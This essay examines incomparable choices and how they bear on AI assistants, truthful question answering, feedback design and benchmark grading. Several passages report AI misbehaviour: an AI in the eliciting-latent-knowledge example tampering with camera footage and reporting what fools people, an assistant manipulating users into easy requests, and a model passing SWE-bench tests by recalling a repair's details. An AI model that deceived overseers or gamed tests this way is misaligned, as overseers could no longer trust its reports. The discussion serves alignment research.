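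Sen illustrates the distinction with a grimmer case. Ashraf can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, which would kill no one, or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Even after thinking it through as fully as anyone could, he may be unable to say that either loss is at least as bad as the other. He can still judge either loss to be less bad than the destruction of all Iraq, so he has reason to choose one of them over that. Sen insists that this leaves no comparison unanswered, because saving Nineveh is not at least as good as saving the thousand, nor is the reverse true.

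Other gaps in a ranking are *tentative*, in Sen's term, because more information or thought might close them. Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old story, starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better. One haystack probably was better, but eating either would have been better than starving. Similarly, a delegate with a deadline sometimes does better to pick either option than to miss the deadline trying to rank them.

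Removing inferior options needs care if parity exists. Suppose a firm chair and a soft chair are on a par for comfort, and the firm one is slightly cheaper. The firm chair is not worse in either respect and is better in one, but Chang points out that this doesn't make it better overall. A grader who records only that it is "not worse" for comfort could wrongly discard the soft chair. The dominance test in the previous section avoided this problem because every plan had a numerical score on each quality.

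Someone who takes one of several maximal options may be *picking* rather than *choosing*, a distinction the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew in 1977. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take, and pick when they are indifferent. A shopper facing a shelf of identical cereal boxes has a reason to take a box but no reason to take any particular one. Sunstein thinks that picking has large advantages because it is easier, and that even government officials should sometimes do it.

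Stone distinguishes picking from a formal lottery, such as a coin toss, in *The Concept of Picking*. A shopper who grabs the nearest box doesn't give every box an equal chance. A language model that produces the harbour poem in nineteen samples out of twenty doesn't give every possible poem an equal chance either, even though each sample is random.

Picking works well for identical boxes, but *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* starts from the observation that it seems wrong in hard cases. Chang says a person facing options on a par can instead *commit* to one. Someone torn between law and philosophy can put herself behind the financial security of a legal career, and so give herself a new reason to become a lawyer. Or she can *drift* into law because it is the easiest path or will please her parents. Chang counts both as rational, since the existing reasons forbid neither career. It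 is a little mysterious how an act of will can create a reason, and Chang concedes that the idea may seem strange. She limits the power to cases where the other reasons are on a par, so nobody can use it to create a reason for murder.

### Tossing a coin, committing or asking

An assistant who has to hand over one of the two poems can toss a coin, settle on one kind of poem, or ask the requester. When the assistant doesn't know which poem is better, asking is useful if the requester knows something the assistant doesn't. If each poem is equally likely to be the better one, a coin toss loses half the difference in quality on average, which may matter less than the nuisance of a question.

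If the problem is vagueness, there may be no true ranking to ask about. The assistant can still ask how much weight to give sound, or choose a reasonable weight and keep to it. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) treats uncertainty about values in AI safety as a problem of vagueness that arises when people design, train and deploy a system. On that view, an engineer may have set the weight long before any user could be asked.

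If Raz is right, either poem is a reasonable choice, and the assistant can pick one at random unless the requester wants a particular one. A requester who asks for the rhymed poem has made a more specific request, which the assistant can now meet, so Chang's objection that the want changes the question is not a problem here.

The case for asking the requester is strongest when the options are on a par, because a delegate who decides takes away the requester's chance to commit to one. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that robots cannot create reasons by committing. A machine could adopt a policy of writing storm poems, but that wouldn't be a commitment in Chang's sense.

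Chang made a similar case about AI in a New Statesman column (2021), objecting that AI allows only for one option to be better or for the options to be equal, in which case a coin can decide. *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (The Dartmouth, 2024) reports a talk in which she proposed another output, deferring to a human. *The Parity Model* (Oxford's Faculty of Law) describes a project she leads to develop the idea, with a grant from the UK's national research funder. She is partly targeting the common practice of adjusting weights until the results look acceptable, which *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* (Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI) describes for decisions such as hiring.

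A system has to recognise a hard choice before it can defer. Wang argues that agents built on multi-objective optimisation cannot do this. A weighted sum turns every pair of options into a win or a tie. A Pareto front leaves some pairs unranked, but some of those are easy choices, as the example of the Holocaust and the cake showed. Parity is also difficult to handle because, according to Laitinen and Sahlgren, it is not transitive. A program that treats "neither is better" as a tie will put all three poems in one group and lose the information that the revised harbour poem is better than the original.

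Deferring every time would also be tiresome. Chang's hard choices include haircuts and toasters, and few people want an assistant that consults them about each one. Wang adds that keeping a human in the loop is not enough in many settings, and a car that has to brake or swerve can't wait for its passenger to decide. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* argues that whether to delegate a choice depends on its structure, not its stakes. The structure shows whether the person can contribute something the machine can't. But the stakes surely affect whether it is worth interrupting them, and since drifting is rational on Chang's account, an assistant does its owner little wrong by choosing the colour of a toaster.

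### When the same choice comes up again

A series of choices can leave someone worse off even if each choice is acceptable on its own. Suppose a buyer finds neither a £200 oak chair nor a steel chair better, and taking £15 off the oak one doesn't change that. On Monday, her AI agent reserves the oak chair at £185. On Tuesday, it switches to the steel chair, which is no worse. On Wednesday, it switches back to the oak chair, which now costs £200 but is still no worse than the steel one. She ends up paying £15 more for the chair the agent reserved on Monday.

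Decision theorists call a series of trades like this a *money pump*. It wouldn't work on an agent that ranked every pair. If the two chairs were exactly equal at £200, the oak chair would be better at £185 and the agent would have kept it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reviews the dispute over what money pumps show about rationality. Johan Gustafsson uses one to argue that rational agents must have complete preferences. Elliott Thornley replies that an agent can leave some pairs unranked and still avoid the loss if it never accepts an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The buyer's agent gave up the oak chair at £185, so it would refuse to take it back at £200 and would keep the steel one. Sami Petersen has since developed this reply into a formal rule for choosing over time.

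Gustafsson's argument assumes that what it is rational to do now depends only on what is still ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these replies cast doubt on that principle. Ignoring what happened on Tuesday costs £15, which is a good reason to refuse the oak chair on Wednesday, even if it can seem odd to refuse it because of a past event. The rule requires a record of earlier refusals, so an assistant that starts each conversation afresh can't follow it.

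Committing, in Chang's sense, isn't enough to prevent the loss. She says a commitment doesn't bind anyone in the future, so the buyer could commit to steel on Tuesday and oak on Wednesday. She distinguishes commitment from what decision theorists call *resolute choice*, which means adopting a plan and sticking to it.

Inconsistent picks can cause trouble even when prices never change. If a buyer wants six matching chairs and the agent tosses a fair coin between two designs for each chair, the chance that all six match is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32. The agent should toss once and order six of the chosen design. The chairs only need to match within one order, so this is no reason to send every other customer the same design.

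### Incomparable values in AI alignment

AI researchers usually represent what a person wants with a reward or utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that these functions can only approximate human preferences, because people have *preferential gaps*, which are pairs of options where they neither prefer one option nor like both equally. For example, a person might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They propose modelling human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by standards such as freedom and security, then combines the results where possible, and finally acts on a ranking that may still have gaps.

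They suggest several ways to record the gaps, including giving each option a range of values instead of one number. Suppose one poem counts as better only if its whole range lies above the other's. Giving the storm poem 4 to 9, the harbour poem 5 to 6 and the revised harbour poem 6.5 to 7 reproduces the editor's judgements. However, this method fails if a slightly improved storm poem would also be neither better nor worse than the original harbour poem. The revised harbour range must start above the top of the original harbour range but no higher than the top of the original storm range, so the original storm range must have a higher top than the original harbour range. The same reasoning about the revised storm poem gives the original harbour range the higher top, and these can't both be true.

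Giving each poem separate scores for sound and imagery, and comparing the poems by dominance, avoids the contradiction. Under dominance, one poem is better than another only if it scores at least as high on both qualities and higher on at least one. If the harbour poem scores 8 for sound and 4 for imagery, and the storm poem scores 4 for sound and 8 for imagery, neither is better. Raising either poem's stronger score by half a point improves that poem but still doesn't make it better than the other.

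Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to preserve such gaps partly for the sake of faithfulness. A system that ranked every career might steer people towards its top choice before they had formed a preference. They accept that people are typically willing to trade off their values within a single context, so one utility function can represent them there. This seems to overstate people's willingness, since the editor got stuck choosing between two short poems.

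Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' other reason is safety, because an assistant that adds up reward across all its tasks has an incentive to manoeuvre users into making requests that are easy to satisfy. Building on Thornley's work, they propose that the assistant should rank all outcomes within a given sequence of tasks, but leave outcomes from different sequences unranked relative to each other. It would still try to do each task well, but would have no consistent preference for the user to ask for something else. They say it remains unclear how to engineer such preferences at scale.

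## Whether a truthful question answerer could make the choice

A *truthful question answerer* is an AI system that answers every question with what it has best reason to believe true. It would be convenient to leave these choices to such a system. An editor could ask which sea poem to print, a council could ask what to build on its car park, and both could follow the answers.

If this worked, it would simplify AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people want, because developers would only have to make the systems truthful. The argument runs:

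1. People can put any task as a question. Instead of asking for a short poem about the sea, they can ask, "What is the best response to a request for a short poem about the sea?"
2. A truthful question answerer gives the true answer, as far as the evidence allows.
3. An aligned system is one that acts on the true answer.
4. So a truthful question answerer, plus a simple program that carries out its answers, is aligned.

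Truth is an attractive training target because a model trained to say what people would say copies their mistakes, and a model trained to please them may learn to flatter. Robert Wiblin describes a proposal called "Scientist AI" in his introduction to an interview with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the founder of LawZero. Bengio wants developers to train AI to model what is true, rather than predict what a person would say or produce responses people would rate highly. He thinks this would let companies overcome problems such as lying and unintended goals, and he has been developing mathematical proofs to support the claim. His proposal doesn't commit him to the argument above, since a system can be honest without being used to choose poems.

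Truthfulness is hard to achieve even by itself. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond by searching for actions that lead to good-looking camera footage. Tampering with the camera is one way to get such footage. An AI that predicts the footage correctly must in some sense know about the tampering, and the problem is to train it to tell us. If people train it only on questions they can answer themselves, a *direct translator*, which puts what the AI knows into words, will do no better than a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. Their answers differ when the footage fools people, which is when an honest answer matters most.

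The same report discusses *Truthful AI*, which proposes a family of norms against AI systems deliberately misrepresenting reality, and gives the human simulator as a simple example of an obstacle to meeting them. If a system met these norms, a council could rely on its figures for traffic and drainage, which would be very useful. But a norm against misrepresentation only rules outputs out, so the system could still give any accurate plan for the car park or say nothing.

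### Asking for the best response

Suppose somebody has solved these problems, and the editor asks the machine for the best short poem about the sea. She is assuming that there is a best one. If there isn't, as with the harbour poem and the storm poem, the machine can truthfully tell her so, but she still won't have a poem to print.

A user who wants a poem can try different questions. "Name a poem that no other poem beats" may have thousands of true answers, and truthfulness doesn't help the machine pick one. "List every acceptable poem" has a single true answer, but it is too long for anyone to read. The true answer to "Which poem are you going to give me?" depends on what the machine does next, so it can name any poem and make the answer true by providing that poem.

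A truthful machine asked an incomplete question, such as "What is the best chair?", could reply that a particular steel chair is best if the chair is for a kitchen and the buyer would pay £40 to save a kilogram of weight. Answers like this are useful, but the buyer still has to decide whether saving a kilogram is worth £40.

The argument does work when agreed standards single out one output, as in the question about the divisors of 196 and much of the heating engineer's work. It also works when the machine isn't sure which output is best, because it can give its best guess.

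*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* uses a formal model that shows where the difficulty enters. It represents the meaning of ordinary language by a function

Answer: *Q* × Δ(*S*) → *A*,

which takes a question from *Q* and a state of belief from Δ(*S*) and returns an answer from *A*. In its example, someone asks whether there is a cat in the room, and the answer is that there was until recently but it has probably just left. A function returns exactly one answer for each input. Even here something had to select it, since "probably not" would also have been true. A visitor with an allergy would want to hear about the recent cat, and somebody about to lock the door might not care.

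For an open-ended request, the function could return a set of answers, and then somebody has to pick one. Or it could take a third input, *v*, describing what the asker values, and return the answer that suits *v* best. This may produce a single poem, but only if whoever supplied *v* has said enough about rhyme, mood and other qualities to settle the choice.

### Deciding what is true and deciding what to say

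A 2021 forum discussion reached the same difficulty from the technical side. It began with a post that came out of work with Paul Christiano. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* compares two models that share a picture of the world and deduce statements from it. One translates the question into a logical statement, works out the answer from its deductions and translates the answer into ordinary language. The other treats the question as a string of characters and searches its deductions for what a human would say in reply to that string. The two models closely resemble the direct translator and the human simulator, respectively.

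The post raises the concern that mimicking human answers may be simpler than answering honestly. The honest model needs a complete translation between its internal statements and human language, while the mimic only has to look up what people say, so training that favours simple models could produce the mimic. One remedy the post examines is to favour models in which both methods give the same answer whenever a human would understand the question. The post also identifies a serious flaw in this remedy, because a model could pass the test by representing humans as understanding nothing, so that the test never applied.

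A commenter asked what the honest answer to an open question is. Much of answering is deciding what is relevant, important or useful to mention, so the commenter separated deciding which things are true from deciding which true thing to say. "How many chairs are in this room?" settles what to say, since the asker wants a number. But "How should I go about designing a chair?" has a great many true replies, which might begin with the height of the sitter's knees, the strength of glued joints or the price of oak. To match a human's reply, the honest method would have to pick the same one from a huge set of honest answers, which seems to require predicting the human. It is then hard to say how the honest model differs from the mimic.

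The commenter first made a stronger claim, that a model trained only on questions that settle what to say can learn to decide perfectly what is true without learning anything that helps it decide what to say. The commenter's reason was that deciding what to say depends partly on human values. In an edit, the commenter called this claim foolish and suggested instead that a model that chose very well among true answers would probably be doing something close to predicting the human. The original argument suggests that learning the first skill may not bring the second, but doesn't show that it never does. That leaves room to defend truthful question answering, since the defense only requires the second skill to follow in practice.

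This seems right about what the model has to know, but knowing what people care about is different from saying what they would say. A doctor who knows that her patient dreads surgery will mention a drug the patient has never heard of. She chooses what to say by predicting the patient's concerns, but she hasn't predicted anyone's answer and needn't repeat anyone's mistakes. An honest model could likewise use the asker's values to select among its own beliefs. It would still differ from the mimic whenever people were wrong about the facts.

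The commenter also doubted that anyone could train a model to make such selections by using answers known to be correct. People can be very sure how many chairs a room contains, and physical laws constrain the world so tightly that a model can generalise from few examples. The commenter guessed that nothing similar holds for preferences. That may be too pessimistic about broad preferences, since nearly everyone wants a chair that doesn't collapse, and people have written a great deal about what they like. The doubt is more convincing for finer choices, such as whether a particular buyer would rather hear about joints or upholstery.

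Christiano was more hopeful. He thought developers could train on narrow questions, become confident that they had the honest model, and then use it for other things, though becoming confident was the hard part. Once a model reliably reported what it knew, he thought, most questions about what is useful could be handled. For example, two systems might debate which answer was better overall while the honest model checked closed questions along the way. He also thought other problems were more likely to make the whole approach fail.

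The commenter replied that a debate moves much of the problem without solving it. "Which answer is better, Alice's or Bob's?" is a closed question in form, because it allows only a few replies. But answering such questions well in general still takes a full model of human values, and people would have to ask whether the judge was judging honestly or predicting human judgements.

### Three true summaries

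Suppose that consultants have written eighty pages on plan A, the flats, and a councillor asks for a summary in one sentence. With some invented findings, each of these could be accurate:

- The scheme would provide 60 homes within the council's budget, 12 of them at reduced rents.
- The scheme would build over the last open site in the town centre, and 130 of the 200 residents who answered the consultation opposed it.
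- The cost estimate assumes clean soil, but nobody has tested the ground under the car park.

A councillor who read only about the homes would probably vote for the scheme. The sentence about the open site might turn her against it, and the one about the soil might lead her to ask for a survey.

A stricter standard of honesty would also forbid misleading her, so it would count against the sentence about the homes if she came away thinking that nobody had objected. But any single sentence omits nearly everything in the report, so the standard has to specify which omissions matter. It could require the summary to leave her with the opinion she would have formed by reading all eighty pages. That test is factual, but "Vote no" would pass it if that is how she would have voted, and most councillors expect more from a summary. A colleague who didn't care about open land would also need a different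 summary.

Three sentences would be enough for all the facts above, and the councillor would be much better informed. The system would still have to choose whether a fourth sentence should cover noise or bats.

### Asking what the user would prefer on reflection

A defender of the argument can replace "best" with something more factual and ask, "Which of these outputs would this user prefer after careful reflection?" A machine with detailed information about the user could often give a useful answer. For example, a chair buyer who moves house every year might like a heavy oak chair in the shop but prefer a light one after thinking about the stairs.

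For a poem, the preference that counts is presumably the one the requester would have on reflection. For the car park, it could be that of the councillors, the shopkeepers or the neighbours. The machine could truthfully report what each group would prefer on reflection, but somebody would still have to decide which group's preference counts.

Whether an answer can be trusted also depends on the state of the person giving it. In the 2021 discussion, the commenter imagined relying on the answers of someone called Alice. Nobody would trust her answers if a blackmailer had threatened her, but it is less clear whether to trust them if she is afraid, mildly anxious, unusually optimistic or slightly distracted. Some of these states may be appropriate, since fear can be a sensible reaction to something frightening. We would also want a reliable answer about whether a given state makes Alice less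 reliable.

Reflection may not lead to a single answer, either. Suppose the editor takes a week to decide between the harbour poem and the storm poem. If she spends the week reading ballads, she will come to prefer the rhymed harbour poem, but if she spends it on a windy coast, she will prefer the storm poem. The machine might truthfully report that she would choose the storm poem in 60 of every 100 likely weeks. Somebody would still have to adopt the rule of choosing the poem she would prefer in most of those weeks, and there would be little reason to follow that rule if the split were 51 to 49.

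This method works if every reasonable way of reflecting leads to the same output, because the user really does prefer that output. If different ways lead to different outputs, a truthful machine would report that the user has no settled preference. And if Chang is right that people can settle some hard choices by committing to an option, predicting that the editor would commit to the storm poem does not commit her to it.

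### Delegating to a chain of future people

Christiano and colleagues don't expect their method to answer questions about what is best. They want *narrow elicitation*, which means getting answers to questions that already make sense to the person asking and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. For example, someone might ask whether a chair is the one they were sitting on a minute ago. Even an AI that described the world as constantly changing physical fields should say yes if the chair has just stood there. If somebody had secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike, it would be plainly wrong to say that nothing had happened to it. The question "How good are the consequences of this action?" is far outside narrow elicitation.

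In an appendix, they sketch how answers to narrow questions might still guide a powerful AI. They call the approach *indirect normativity*, because it specifies a procedure for working out what is good instead of saying what is good. In a simplified world without chance events, it goes like this:

1. The AI considers many possible actions, each leading to a possible world. These worlds contain people to whom the user could delegate, such as versions of the user tomorrow.
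2. The user asks narrow questions about what happens to these people over the next 24 hours. Perhaps one version of the user was fed and another missed a meal. The user picks a favourite, *H*₁.
3. *H*₁ picks a favourite, *H*₂, in the same way. *H*₁ is in the future, so the AI has to predict the choice.
4. *H*₂ picks *H*₃, and so on for a long time. The AI then takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like most.

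Nobody in the chain has to judge the distant future before they are ready. The user only has to recognise a decent tomorrow, and later delegates will hopefully have learned enough to judge consequences that the user can't understand today. The AI has to keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and let them decide how to use both, but it doesn't have to predict the delegates' conclusions in detail.

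The scheme assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI pursues complicated plans. It also assumes that we would accept AI systems that mostly wait for future people to work out what is good. Small errors could add up, because if each daily handover had one chance in a thousand of going permanently wrong, there would be only about a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand days, or less than three years, without a failure. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run the same risk, because each day's choices affect who they will be tomorrow. This fairly answers the charge that the scheme adds a new danger, though they admit it is not at all clear that the process leads somewhere good.

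Subtle manipulation is a harder problem. In one example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips shows someone a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement, and five years later the viewer devotes their time to making paperclips. Nothing along the way looked wrong, so narrow questions wouldn't reveal the cause. The proposed remedy is to compare many futures that looked equally good beforehand. In almost all of them the viewer has no special interest in paperclips, so the AI should discount the future where they do.

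But the unusual future is sometimes the healthy one. If most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, averaging over possible atmospheres would favour madness. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a presumption in favour of conditions like those to which humans are adapted. This is sensible, but it is also a further judgement about which kinds of reflection count.

The procedure is designed for the long-term future, and it suits the car park less well. Waiting for wiser people is reasonable if the question can wait, but the council may have to decide by spring, and once it has built the flats it can't easily replace them with a park. Five councillors would also start five chains, and somebody would have to combine them. Even the last delegate might find neither of two actions better than the other.

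At each link, the AI reports or predicts facts, and the choice depends on a person's preference. The appendix therefore supports a weaker claim than the original argument, namely that honest answers to narrow questions might be enough to make a powerful AI safe, provided that people's own choices, some of them predicted, direct it. This claim is more plausible, and it doesn't require a true answer to "What is best?"

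### Penalising only clearly worse answers

In the forum discussion, Christiano also suggested changing the feedback. Instead of training a model to reproduce a human's answer, developers could ask whether one answer was much more wrong than another. Christiano and colleagues give a simple version. It uses a *loss*, which is a penalty that training tries to reduce:

- Take an answer and generate an alternative to it.
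- If a person judges the answer unambiguously worse than the alternative, give it a loss of 1.
- Otherwise, give it a loss of 0.

A model that has to match human answers exactly must copy every arbitrary choice of words, and a human simulator will do this better than an honest model. Under the more forgiving rule, "nine" and "196 has nine divisors" both get a loss of 0.

The rule also gives sensible results for the sea poems. A poem about mountains gets a loss of 1 when compared with either sea poem. The harbour poem and the storm poem get a loss of 0 when compared with each other, whichever one the judge is grading. The original harbour poem gets a loss of 1 against the revised version if the judge thinks the new adjective is clearly better. If the judgements are consistent, they form a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Unlike marks out of ten, a partial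 order can record all of the editor's opinions.

Training repeats the comparison many times, however, and the average loss is again a single number, equal to the share of alternatives that clearly beat the answer. Suppose one alternative in fifty clearly beats the original harbour poem, and one in a hundred clearly beats the storm poem. The average losses are then 0.02 and 0.01, so training favours the storm poem, though the editor ranks neither above the other. The losses differ only because of which alternatives the system happened to generate.

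If no alternative clearly beats either poem, both have an average loss of zero, so this feedback does not favor either one. Which poem the model writes then depends on the probabilities it had before this feedback and on side effects of its other training.

The inventors point out a limit with factual questions. If the diamond stays in the room, a 10 percent estimate that it would stay is not unambiguously worse than a 90 percent estimate, because unlikely things happen. They think a more realistic set-up would solve this, and that developers can also estimate a model's probabilities by drawing many samples from it.

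They also suggest training an AI critic to point out how a human judge might be mistaken. They accept that judges would then withhold more verdicts, as long as enough confident ones remain. This caution does little harm for a factual question, because an honest model can still answer from its own knowledge of the world. When judges compare poems, however, each withheld verdict leaves another pair unranked in the feedback.

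### Stating the consequences and letting people choose

The machine could also predict what each option would lead to and let people decide, as policymakers did with the simulated rules for allocating livers. This fits narrow elicitation well, because questions such as whether plan A would flood the cellar next door have right answers. A truthful machine could answer them without having an opinion about homes and parks.

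A truthful question answerer still has to decide which consequences to mention. Plan A would affect rents, the bus stop, the light in a school playground and the council's debts in 2060. A complete list would never end, and a short one involves the same kind of selection as the councillor's summary. The councillor can reduce this problem by asking, "Have you left out anything that would change my mind?" If the machine can predict her reactions, it can answer truthfully, and its answer would have included the untested soil. This may be one of the best uses of a truthful question answerer.

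The question doesn't always settle the matter, though. One omitted fact might turn the councillor against the flats, and the next might make her favour them again. If her opinion depends on the order in which she hears the facts, the machine influences it by choosing that order, even though everything it says is true.

This method suits poems less well. Someone who asks for a poem doesn't want to compare a thousand of them, and a poem's main consequence is its effect on the reader. The system would have to produce a shortlist or a single poem, and so would make much of the choice itself.

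### If there are facts about what is best

A moral realist could object that most of this discussion assumes values come from people. Moral realism is the view that some claims about what is good or right are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct and covers choices like these, "What should I say to this person?" has a true answer, just as "How many chairs are in this room?" does. Deciding what to say would then be part of deciding what is true, and a machine that could discover moral truths could do both.

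Separating the two decisions doesn't refute this reply, because the second may still have a true answer. The reply is also appealing for serious choices, because most people would say that a plan relying on forged safety tests is wrong, not just that residents would dislike it if they knew. A machine that could report only what people prefer would leave out that judgment.

However, realism doesn't imply that one option is always best. A realist can hold that two options are incomparable, or on a par, in which case the true answer is that neither is better. Someone can also be a realist about whether cruelty is wrong without being a realist about which of two poems about the sea is better.

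Checking the machine would also be difficult. Developers could train it on moral questions that nearly everyone answers confidently, but a system that reported moral facts would give the same answers to those as one that predicted human opinion. An investigator might eventually open the vault to see whether the diamond is there, but it is hard to think of a similar check that would show which of the two systems the developers had trained.

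Even a reliable report of what is best might not be what the user asked for. Suppose the editor asks for a short poem about the sea when the best thing she could do this morning is ring her mother. A system that told her to do that instead of writing the poem would be acting on a true answer, but few people would call it a good assistant. The realist can plausibly reply that it is usually best to respect what people ask for, but many different poems would respect her request equally well.

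## What right-or-wrong grades and rubrics record

Developers don't need to know which output is best in order to grade one. They can ask whether it is good enough and record a yes or a no. For a given request, such a grade is a function

*g*: *Y* → {0, 1},

where *Y* contains every possible output. Outputs that pass get 1 and all others get 0. For the question about the divisors of 196, this is nearly all that a user would want to know about a reply. A poem or a plan for a car park has many other qualities that someone might care about, and a single 1 can't record them.

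### What a pass or a fail leaves out

Suppose the council passes any plan with at least 2 points for homes and 2 for green space. Plans A (9, 2), B (2, 9), C (5, 5) and D (4, 4) then all get a 1. The grade leaves out

- how far a plan exceeds the minimum, since C and D get the same grade although C has more homes and more green space;
- which trade-off the plan makes, since a block of flats and a park get the same grade;
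- whom the plan suits, since the grade is the same for a family waiting for a home and for a neighbour who wants a quiet garden;
- any property that only a set of outputs has, such as variety.

If the council raised the minimum to 5 on both counts, only C would pass, but whoever set the minimum would have chosen C.

Raising the minimum doesn't help with variety, because *g* grades one poem at a time and gives every copy the same grade as the original. If a model writes fifty poems about the sea, fifty copies of the harbour poem earn 50 points, and so do fifty different competent poems.

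A failing grade also doesn't show why an output failed. If the task is to write a short poem about the sea, a poem about mountains and a ninety-line poem about the sea both get 0, though the second may only need cutting. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* that grades for open-ended work should distinguish between kinds of failure. They train a model to write small web applications. An application gets 0 if its format is invalid or its source code contains errors, 0.1 if it fails when it runs, and more than 0.2 if it runs, depending on which requirements it misses and how badly. These grades are more informative than a pass or fail, though they still don't distinguish an invalid format from errors in the source code.

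### Two grading errors

A grade can also be wrong by its own standard. A grader can reject an acceptable output, often because it differs from the *reference*, the example answer the grader uses. A grader can also pass an unacceptable output because nobody measured the quality it lacks.

A grading program can make both errors even on the question about 196. One that searches replies for the character "9" rejects "nine" and passes "19". This is easy to fix because there are few ways to write the number. For the sea poem, a program that compared each reply with a reference poem would reject almost every acceptable poem. A program that checked only for fewer than twenty lines and the word "sea" would reject far fewer acceptable poems, but it would pass a string of stock phrases.

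A stricter test usually accepts fewer bad outputs but rejects more good ones. A developer can reduce both errors by measuring the right things, which is harder when much of the task is working out what those things are.

### Tests for computer code

Computer code seems well suited to right-or-wrong grades, because a program either passes a test or doesn't. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of 500 programming problems, uses this kind of grading. Each problem comes from a real bug report in an open-source project. The model receives the report and the project's code, and has to write a fix. Some tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that everything else still works. The fix has to pass all the tests, which the model never sees.

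OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Expert programmers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three experts on each, and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of the remaining problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they found.

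The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests required specific implementation details that a correct repair didn't need. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and 5.1 percent had miscellaneous flaws.

One problem was to make a diagram-drawing tool read the type labels in a program. The original programmer had written a function called `get_annotation` as part of the fix, and the tests imported it by that name. The description didn't mention the name, so a model could solve the problem and still fail because it had called its function something else. Another problem came from a change that repaired three faults, and its tests covered all three although its description covered only one.

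These percentages apply only to problems that a strong model often failed, where one would expect bad tests. Still, 59.4 percent of 138 is 82 problems, so about 16 percent of the full set is flawed even if all the unaudited problems are sound.

A model trained on the original repair can pass such tests by reproducing the repair's arbitrary details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly require, and the model's working notes included information about that parameter from the project's release history. A good programmer who picked another name would have failed the test.

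Tests can also make the opposite error and pass code that isn't good enough. Two studies by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examine this error by comparing test results with whether a project could *merge* the code, meaning accept it. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the original programmers' tests in 38 percent of attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

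Only four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or typing problems. The main function of one didn't work properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change fit to merge, about a third of the time the original work had taken. The sample is tiny, and METR made the judgements itself. The two projects also have higher standards than most code has to meet.

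For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. (A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed the tests.

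The maintainers gave three main reasons. Some changes didn't fix the fault or had bugs, some broke other parts of the project, and others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests might have caught the first two problems. The third is harder to test for because it concerns the people who have to read and maintain the code.

The maintainers weren't a perfect standard either. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68 percent. Yet on average they rated these changes as about 90 percent of the way to being ready. Reviewers who broadly agree on how good a change is can evidently disagree on whether it passes. METR adjusted for this by counting a 68 percent acceptance rate as a score of 100, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would score 50. On average, the test results were 34.9 percentage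 points higher than the maintainers' verdicts before the adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it.

METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests and found wrongly rejected work on only one of the 27 problems they covered. OpenAI's audit found wrongful rejections to be more common, but it looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, where such rejections would be concentrated.

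Test scores can still help compare models, as METR says. The agents also had only one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally receive comments and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may have narrowed the gap. Still, the study shows that passing the tests was a different standard from being acceptable to a maintainer, even for work that programmers often treat as having right and wrong answers.

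### Rubrics and their points

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, usually with points, that a grader uses to mark an output. The grader is often an *AI judge*, a language model that reads the request, the output and a criterion, and decides whether the output meets it. A program then adds up the points.

Take the councillor who wanted a short summary of the consultants' report on the flats. Somebody might write a rubric with four criteria and mark three summaries against it:

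| Criterion | Points | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the number of homes and the cost | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reports the residents' opposition | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Warns that nobody has tested the soil | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is under 60 words | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Summaries 1 and 2 earn the same total, though they might lead the councillor to opposite votes. Four yes-or-no criteria allow sixteen patterns of marks, but these points produce only nine different totals. Four of the patterns, for instance, add up to 5. Anyone who keeps the individual marks can still tell the two summaries apart.

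Summary 3 comes last here, although it is the only one to report both the homes and the opposition. If the soil and the length were worth 1 point each instead of 2, the totals would be 5, 5 and 6, and Summary 3 would come first without any change to the summaries. The points are weights that somebody chose, and the total is a weighted sum like the council's.

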